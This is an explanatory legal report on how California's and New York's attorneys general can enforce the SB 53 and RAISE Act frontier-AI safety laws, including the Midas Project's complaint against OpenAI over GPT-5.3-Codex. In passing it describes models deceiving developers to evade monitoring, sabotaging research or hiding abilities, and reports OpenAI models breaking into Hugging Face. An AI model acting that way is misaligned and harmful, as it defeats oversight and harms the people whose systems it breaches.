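# Attorney-general enforcement of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

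## The two laws and the offices that enforce them

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Both laws require the companies that build these models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Both also forbid materially false statements about those risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 news report, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. A company that breaks these rules can owe a civil penalty, and in each state the attorney general sues for it.

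A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. The office investigates people and companies that may have broken state law, sues them in the state's name, and defends the state when others sue it. Voters in California and New York elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the two may disagree about which companies to pursue.

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a violator to pay to the state. It requires no criminal conviction and, unlike damages, does not compensate an injured person. Someone harmed by an AI model cannot sue for the penalties in either law.

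### Which models and companies the laws cover

The definitions in the two laws match almost word for word because New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to follow California's. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training that the developer adds to an existing model. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, uses the same figure.

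A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A fast-growing company can therefore become a large frontier developer on 1 January without changing its models.

Both laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

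- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Neither law covers risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form. Most harms people now complain about from chatbots, such as defamation or bad advice to one user, fall outside both laws.

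Both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth kind does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. So if thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not trigger a report in either state.

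New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large developers | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
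| Review the framework | Large developers | Yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Same |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large developers | Same deadline | Same |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts |
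| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Disclose an incident that poses imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
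| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large developers | Yes | Yes |
| Register with the state | Large developers | No such duty | Yes, with renewal every two years |

The basic transparency report gives only the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. Companies already publish much of this in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, and both laws accept a system card that contains the required information.

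The table lists internal use separately because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. Developers confidentially send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so how much the state learns depends partly on how much they assess.

The gap between the states' incident-reporting rules is wider than the two deadlines suggest because the clocks start at different points. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, while New York counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company that is still investigating may therefore already be late in New York. The 24-hour disclosure is a separate duty and goes to the appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*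 (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, a developer that has alerted the police must still report to the New York office within 72 hours.

The ban on false statements does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

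### No minimum safety test

Neither law names an evaluation or score that a model has to pass, or a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September 2025 analysis of the California bill, *SB 53* (2025), that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

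The duty to test comes mainly from the developer's own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer would regard a model as capable of catastrophe, the safeguards it then applies and its use of outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the law requires it to follow what it wrote. If a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and then releases one without that test, it has broken its framework and therefore the law. A rival that never promised the test has probably broken nothing, provided that its framework still addresses all ten subjects.

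This gives a careful developer a reason to promise less. The laws limit this in a few ways. A framework that omits a required subject does not comply, and a developer must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days, so it cannot quietly drop a commitment. But neither law forbids an openly weaker framework. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" may give its attorney general a somewhat better argument against a vague document than California's wording does, though it is unclear how much weight a court would give those two words.

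### How the laws became narrower

California's legislature first passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened an expert group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drafted SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

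To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers scaled back SB 53 before passing it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

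New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She signed the replacement text, S. 8828 and its Assembly counterpart A. 9449, on 27 March 2026, but copies of the superseded text still circulate.

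The June 2025 text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It would have required appropriate safeguards against that risk, and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers would have sent incident reports directly to the attorney general and the state's emergency-services division, and the attorney general could have demanded a developer's safety protocol with almost no redactions. The final text dropped all of these provisions. The attorney general can therefore no longer argue that a model was too dangerous to release, only that a document was deficient, a statement was false, a report was missing or a commitment was broken.

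The final law also lowered the maximum penalties, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one in the June version to $1 million and $3 million. The June version expressly let the attorney general ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, but the final penalty section does not mention injunctions. A company counts as large only if its revenue is above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of one year's revenue for any company in that class. Readers can identify the superseded June text by its penalty section, which is section 1422 of the General Business Law instead of section 1427.

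MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party audits and whistleblower protections among the features of earlier drafts that New York's final law omits, but the June 2025 text already had no audit requirement. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, does require independent audits.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* mentions SB 53 as a separate, earlier law and reports no change to it. Another bill from the 2026 session may still have amended SB 53. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* counts 22 major privacy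 and AI bills that Newsom signed, on subjects that include AI transparency, so anyone preparing a case should check the current code against the 2025 text.

### Who receives the reports

In California the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 requires the office to run a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and a confidential one for the internal-use summaries. The office must review developers' incident reports and, from 1 January 2027, give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year. SB 53 gives it no power to fine developers and no general power to write rules. It may designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, which developers could then follow instead.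 New York's office has the same option.

New York created something closer to a regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT will receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries and keep a register. From 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company, its offices and its contact people. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. DIGIT will publish a list of registered developers, who share the cost of running the scheme.

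The office can enforce registration itself. After notice and a hearing, it may impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the costs. The attorney general must go to court to seek the larger penalties for the other breaches.

DIGIT's rulemaking power could matter more over time. The office may adopt rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to provide follow-up information after an incident or send their frameworks to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, but the statute's examples all concern information. A rule requiring developers to pass a particular safety test would be open to the objection that the legislature had removed such duties from the bill.

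The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), a week before the attorney general announced her own AI enforcement unit. Under DFS guidance, the internal-use summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University, a state university, will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, The Paypers reported.

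In each state, the agency that receives reports under the law is under the governor, who appoints its head. The attorney general can sue without a referral from that agency, and neither law lets the governor veto a case.

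## Which breaches can be penalised, and who may sue

SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four breaches: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own frontier AI framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. California's attorney general cannot seek a penalty under SB 53 merely because a developer acted recklessly.

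In every case the attorney general must first prove that the defendant was a large frontier developer. Revenue should be easy to prove for the best-known companies, but computing power may be harder, because developers seldom publish how many operations a training run took. Some developers have conceded in their own documents that they qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, states that it is the company's framework under SB 53, a document that only large developers have to publish.

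The penalty section does not mention intent or negligence, so a developer can apparently owe a penalty for an accidental breach. It also sets no special standard of proof, so the ordinary civil standard should apply, which requires the attorney general to show that the breach more likely than not happened.

### Missing or deficient documents

Under SB 53, a developer can be penalised for failing to publish its framework or the transparency report for each model, or for failing to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use assessments. The case is simple if the developer published nothing, but harder to prove if a document exists and omits something. The attorney general would compare a framework with the ten subjects it must cover, and a developer that wrote one bland paragraph on each could answer that it had described its "approach", which is all SB 53 requires.

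To penalise a breach of the transparency-report duty, the attorney general must also show that the developer deployed a new or substantially modified model. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as deployment. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a developer that updates its models every few weeks can argue that a particular update was not substantial by its own criteria. A developer can also defend a gap in the report as a redaction, but only if the redaction was necessary for one of the permitted reasons.

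A company that made no internal-use assessment has nothing to summarise for the state, but it may have breached its framework if it promised an assessment in it.

### False or misleading statements

To show a breach of SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements, the attorney general must prove that a statement was materially false or misleading and that it concerned catastrophic risk, the developer's management of that risk or its compliance with its framework. SB 53 does not define "materially", but a court would probably ask whether a reasonable person would have thought the point important, as California courts do in other consumer cases. The ban also covers statements outside official filings, so a statement in a blog post or interview could break it.

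that a statement was reasonable as well as sincere. An executive who sincerely repeats a claim that the company's own tests plainly contradict may have acted in good faith, but the statement was hardly reasonable. Neither state's law specifies who bears the burden of proof on this point. Courts usually put it on the party relying on an exception, in which case the developer would have to produce the test results and internal discussions behind its statement.

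The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its framework and skipped a required safeguard has still failed to comply with the framework.

### Unreported incidents

The attorney general must prove that a critical safety incident occurred, that the developer discovered it, and that 15 days then passed without a report. Most types of incident in the statutory definition require death, injury or a realised catastrophe, so many alarming events will not qualify. If a model has deceived its developer, the developer can argue that the behaviour arose in a test designed to provoke it, or that it did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Both arguments depend on technical evidence that the developer holds.

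The parties may also dispute the date of discovery. An engineer might see strange logs on 1 March that the safety team does not understand until 20 March, and SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. New York's reasonable-belief test leaves less room for this argument.

Under a separate duty, developers must "disclose" an imminent danger to a suitable authority within 24 hours, but the penalty section punishes a failure to "report". A developer could argue that the penalty does not cover a missed disclosure, but that argument looks weak. The penalty clause refers to the section containing both duties, and the legislature told courts to construe the law liberally, as AGORA's copy of the act shows.

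### Breaking the developer's own framework

To establish this breach, the attorney general must identify a commitment in the framework, show that it applied to the model, and prove that the developer did not keep it. The outcome depends heavily on how firmly the company worded the commitment.

OpenAI's framework makes firm commitments to run a set of evaluations on covered models before deployment and to reassess the framework at least once every 12 months. If OpenAI released a covered model without those evaluations, testing records and the release date could prove the breach.

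Other passages would be much harder to enforce. OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, so consulting none would not be a breach. It tailors safeguards to each model "as appropriate", and the passage on mitigations does not tie any safeguard to a particular level of risk. Even the promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels depends on OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about the evidence.

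If a framework is vague, an attorney general could instead argue that the document itself does not comply with the law. SB 53 requires a description of how the developer applies mitigations in response to its assessments, and a passage that describes almost nothing arguably fails that requirement. But the attorney general would then be arguing that the company should have promised more, which California's wording supports only weakly.

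### New York's penalties

The RAISE Act's violations clause, New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), lists the same four breaches and also applies only to large frontier developers. From 1 January 2027, the New York attorney general will therefore have to prove much the same things as her California counterpart. The clause also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm. That argument would not excuse a missing document or a broken commitment, because neither breach requires harm, but it could affect whether an incident was reportable or how severe a violation was.

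DIGIT, not the attorney general, imposes the separate $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing disclosure statement. A full year without a statement would cost $365,000. The developer could ask a court to review DIGIT's decision in an Article 78 proceeding, New York's usual route for challenging a state agency.

The attorney general may be able to seek the larger penalty as well. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* includes a missing disclosure statement among the violations she can pursue. The New York State Senate's S. 8828 supports that reading because it makes the daily penalty "in addition to any other penalty". A developer could reply that the violations clause covers documents a developer must "publish or transmit", whereas a developer "files" a disclosure statement. But filing a document with an office normally involves sending it there, so Wiley Rein's reading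 seems better.

### Smaller developers and court orders

Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but both states' penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore conceal a reportable incident without facing a fine under either law's penalty clause.

Neither act's penalty clause provides for an injunction. An attorney general relying on SB 53's penalty section alone could seek a penalty from a developer that skipped a promised test, but could not ask the court to order the test. The omission in SB 53 looks deliberate, since the act contains detailed rules on injunctions for whistleblowers.

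Broader statutes can fill both gaps. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, has no revenue threshold and allows injunctions. In New York, Section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an order against repeated or persistent illegality, though a single missed report might not qualify.

### What "brought only by the Attorney General" excludes

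SB 53 provides that its civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". District attorneys (California's elected county prosecutors), city attorneys, rival companies and people harmed by a model therefore cannot sue for the $1 million penalty.

The sentence does not expressly bar anyone else from relying on a breach of SB 53 in a different kind of case. The UCL lets a plaintiff "borrow" a violation of another law and treat it as an unlawful business practice. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused the bank of breaking federal rules on disclosing account fees. Congress had repealed the private right to sue under those rules, but the California Supreme Court let the customers bring a UCL claim over the same violation. It reasoned that they were enforcing the UCL rather than the federal statute, and that Congress had left state remedies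 in place.

SB 53 has a similar savings clause, which preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". The UCL was existing law when SB 53 passed, which favours allowing a UCL claim based on a breach of SB 53. A developer would argue that the word "only" goes further than the repeal in *Rose* and shows that the legislature wanted a single enforcer. The California Supreme Court does not let plaintiffs use the UCL to evade an absolute bar on private suits. But SB 53's "only" applies to the penalty, and a UCL plaintiff would seek a different remedy, so the argument for allowing the claim appears stronger.

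District attorneys would find it easiest to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which expressly authorises them to seek injunctions and its own penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without showing a personal loss. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to seek UCL penalties for violations outside his county. SB 53 blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but a district attorney bringing a UCL case would be enforcing state law.

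Private plaintiffs face a much higher barrier. Since Proposition 64 passed in 2004, they can bring a UCL claim only if they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. Someone who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim might meet that test. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let customers sue over locks falsely labelled as American-made because they said they would not otherwise have bought them. But hardly anyone loses money because a developer failed to send a confidential summary to the state. Private plaintiffs who win can obtain only an injunction and restitution (the return of money), not damages or civil penalties.

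New York gives customers less room than California to sue over a breach through consumer-protection law. The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right of action, though it also preserves existing remedies. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), New York's highest court held that the breach of a statute with no private right of action does not by itself support a consumer's deceptive-practices claim. A customer would have to show that the developer's conduct was itself deceptive.

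### Employees who suffer retaliation

In California, whistleblowers can sue in their own right under separate provisions of the Labor Code, which protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, if they had reasonable cause to believe the breach occurred.

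The employee must first show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. But the suit concerns the treatment of the employee and does not let the employee collect the $1 million penalty for the underlying breach. The law firm Steptoe finds no private right of action for the act's other provisions.

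### How long the state has to sue

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not set their own deadlines for suing, so each state's general limitation rules apply.

| Claim | Who can sue | Likely time limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 civil penalty | California attorney general | One year, under Code of Civil Procedure section 340 |
| UCL claim based on a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, district attorneys, some city attorneys, and private plaintiffs who lost money | Four years, under Business and Professions Code section 17208 |
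| RAISE Act civil penalty | New York attorney general | Three years, under Civil Practice Law and Rules section 214 |
| Section 63(12) claim | New York attorney general | Six years, under Civil Practice Law and Rules section 213 |

Section 340 sets a one-year limit on actions for a statutory penalty payable "to the people of this state", which closely matches SB 53's penalty. A year is short for a technical investigation, and California's three-year period for other liabilities created by statute excludes penalties. The attorney general could argue that a continuing failure, such as a framework that remains unpublished, keeps the period from expiring. That argument is weaker for a single false statement, and it is uncertain whether a court would delay the start of the period until the state learned of a concealed breach.

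A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) avoids much of the problem of a short filing deadline. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), the California Supreme Court applied the UCL's four-year limit even though the wage law behind the claim had a shorter one. The extra time may therefore lead California to sue under the UCL despite its lower penalties.

### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

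The first prominent public allegation under SB 53 concerned a promise in OpenAI's safety policy. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated it as OpenAI's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had alleged that OpenAI skipped safeguards this classification required. The safeguards address misalignment, the danger that a model will deceive its developers, sabotage their research or hide its abilities. The group cited OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, and argued that SB 53 had made the policy's commitments legally binding.

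To win such a case, the attorney general would first have to show which document was OpenAI's statutory framework in February. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices beyond them. For conduct after that date, breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework might not violate SB 53, but falsely claiming in public to have kept it still could.

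In February, OpenAI reportedly replied that its policy required the safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. In its system card, the company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High-capability model required them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had interpreted it as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

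SB 53 gives courts no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. A judge might interpret the ambiguity against OpenAI, as courts often do against the author of a contract, or might hesitate to penalise a company for choosing one of two plausible readings. OpenAI could not easily complain that it lacked fair notice, since it wrote the text. The clarification might also cause trouble for OpenAI if it materially changed the policy and the policy was its SB 53 framework, because OpenAI then had to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days.

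Even on OpenAI's reading, the parties would have to argue about the model's autonomy. A spokesperson said that proxy tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but OpenAI conceded in its system card that it had no robust evaluation for this. It also reported there that GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 per cent of simulated network-attack scenarios, up from 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, and said this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI could cite tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges in one suite.

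If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had them. It had monitored internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The allegation is therefore stronger as a failure to follow the framework than as a false statement. The good-faith exception could cover OpenAI's public claim that it had complied, if its reading was reasonable, but would not excuse the missing safeguards.

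The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project renewed its complaint in July, after OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy. He acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute whether the models had reached its highest risk level, "Critical", because one test for that level refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI's newer framework uses the same phrase, so the uncertainty now affects its SB 53 commitments too.

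If the alleged breach was complete when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and the one-year limit applies, the attorney general has until early February 2027 to seek an SB 53 penalty. A UCL claim over the same release could be filed until February 2030.

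## Reports, tips and technical staff available to the attorneys general

A one-year limit on SB 53 penalties would leave California's attorney general little time to discover and investigate a breach. Developers' confidential reports to the state could give early warning, but in both California and New York those reports go to another agency. The attorneys general otherwise rely on published documents, outside complaints and employees who come forward.

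### Confidential reports in California

An incident report can be very brief. Under the section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, it must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but need not. Investigators could use such a report to decide where to look, but it would rarely prove a breach.

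SB 53 gives the attorney general no express right to see these reports. Under the act, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The emergency office could treat the Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, as an appropriate agency, but it is not required to send the department anything. Before sending any report, it must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity.

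The clause names the attorney general as a sender of incident reports, even though developers file them elsewhere, probably because an earlier version of the bill had the attorney general run the reporting system. That was still the plan in July 2025, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, lawmakers had given the job to the emergency office, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). An attorney general could argue that the leftover wording implies access to the reports, but it is a weak basis for claiming a right to them.

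Access to the summaries of internal-use risk assessments is even more restricted. The "may transmit" clause does not mention them, and the emergency office must restrict reports about internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". A state lawyer investigating a false summary would have good grounds to claim that need, but it is unclear whether "personnel" includes another agency's staff. The ambiguity matters because only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing or implausible summary, but the emergency office may be the only public body that can notice one.

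Journalists and watchdog groups cannot get incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports through public-records requests, because SB 53 exempts them from disclosure. Even the incident reports that legislators receive may have trade secrets redacted (CalMatters, 2025).

The emergency office's annual incident report will not name developers, but the total could be informative because so few companies build frontier models. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. If it listed no incidents for the year in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the attorney general would have reason to ask OpenAI why it had not reported one. OpenAI might answer that the break-in did not meet the statutory definition.

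California could also stop receiving some reports, because the emergency office can accept a federal standard in place of the state's even if the federal one doesn't require developers to notify the state. A developer that chose the federal standard and then broke it would violate SB 53. But the attorney general would have to prove that the developer had failed to report to a federal agency, and the relevant records might be in that agency's files.

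### Confidential reports in New York

It is unclear whether New York's attorney general will see all the reports developers send to DIGIT, the AI office within DFS, or only those DIGIT chooses to refer. The attorney general and DFS have cooperated before, jointly announcing settlements with the insurers GEICO and Travelers over data breaches in 2024.

A referral from DIGIT could be more useful than one from California's emergency office. The law firm Alston & Bird describes DFS as having direct regulatory authority over large AI developers, including those outside finance. If DIGIT uses its power to require follow-up information, it could send the attorney general the original report and an explanation of what looks wrong.

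The first internal-use summaries will probably arrive by the end of April 2027, since they are due within 30 days after each quarter. Incident reports could come much sooner because of the 72-hour rule. DIGIT should also publish annual reports, according to *New York's New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*, Government Technology's article on the signing of the original act.

### Published documents and outside complaints

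Anyone can check a new model's system card for the tests that the developer's framework promised. The Midas Project built its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex this way, using OpenAI's policy and system card. Public documents are good evidence of what a company promised but weaker evidence of what it did, because the company decides how much of its testing to describe.

Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review their reports. Someone who wants the state to bring a case therefore has reason to complain to the attorney general as well.

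### Whistleblowers

California's attorney general can receive whistleblower reports directly. An employee may know that a team skipped a test or that managers rewrote a risk summary, and may be able to name the file that proves it. Investigators could then subpoena specific records instead of everything the company holds about a model.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The first should give some idea of whether employees use the channel. It will not reveal which companies they complained about, and a large number of complaints would not necessarily mean many breaches.

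In September 2026, before the RAISE Act took effect, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert urging AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity through her office's confidential portal. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, her office cited the RAISE Act, the state's data-security law (the SHIELD Act), the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the office's general civil powers. A tip about conduct that ended in 2026 could not support a RAISE Act penalty, but it might support a case under the other laws or help investigators decide which practices to check when the act takes effect in January 2027.

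The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so New York employees have to rely on section 740 of the Labor Law, the state's general whistleblower law. Section 740 also covers former employees and independent contractors, but people who go to a public agency must usually first make a good-faith effort to tell their employer.

### New York's ASSET Unit

On 17 November 2026, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. The unit is part of her office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will lead RAISE Act enforcement, develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in the office.

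New York's ASSET Unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The attorney general's office was still looking for attorneys to staff it in late November. Neither account gives a budget or a number of posts, so the announcement is better evidence of James's priorities than of her office's capacity.

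The unit will also have to divide its time between frontier models and other work. It enforces laws on chatbots, AI-generated performers in advertisements, intimate images and data security, and its stated concerns include digital scams and online safety. Cases on those subjects often have identifiable victims and evidence that a lawyer can understand without specialist help. A small unit might therefore bring several of them before attempting a case about a defective risk assessment.

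The New York attorney general's office held a symposium on generative AI with academics, advocates and industry representatives in April 2024, and later published a report on the technology's benefits and risks, according to Legal Newsline's *New York AG issues report on generative AI's benefits and risks* (2024). The symposium may help the office find experts, but it does not provide staff who can examine a developer's test records.

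### California's AI programme and its budget

California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". The Standard's report of the interview, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, gives no staff numbers. Bonta discussed chatbots that harm young people and sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot Grok, so catastrophic risk is at most one part of the programme. His office also has a continuing relationship with OpenAI because it helped oversee the company's restructuring in 2025, so it may understand OpenAI better than it understands other developers.

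The department's estimate for another bill, SB 69, gives a rough idea of what a full programme would cost. The bill would have required the attorney general to set up an AI team, hire or train legal and technical specialists, and work with universities and outside experts. The department expected to need 28 posts and $7 million a year, after spending $3.8 million in the first year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). The figure included outside consultants to advise the department's own AI staff. The department told the committee it could not carry out the bill without extra money, and the bill stalled in committee in August 2025, as CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) shows.

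That estimate covered civil and criminal work on all kinds of AI, so it overstates the cost of enforcing SB 53 alone. Even so, covering $7 million a year would take seven maximum SB 53 penalties annually. Penalties under the act are unlikely to pay for a team of that size.

The SB 69 team would have been only about half a per cent of the department, measured by either budget or posts. The governor proposed $1.3 billion and 6,093 posts for the whole department in 2026–27, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) calculated that this proposal would cut the department's total by 11 posts. The department's civil enforcement lawyers already cover antitrust, consumer protection, corporate fraud and environmental cases, among others.

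California's Department of Justice and Office of Emergency Services both requested money specifically for SB 53. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* marked both requests "Approve as Budgeted" but did not list the amounts. The plan was one chamber's position in the budget negotiations, so it does not show what the agencies received.

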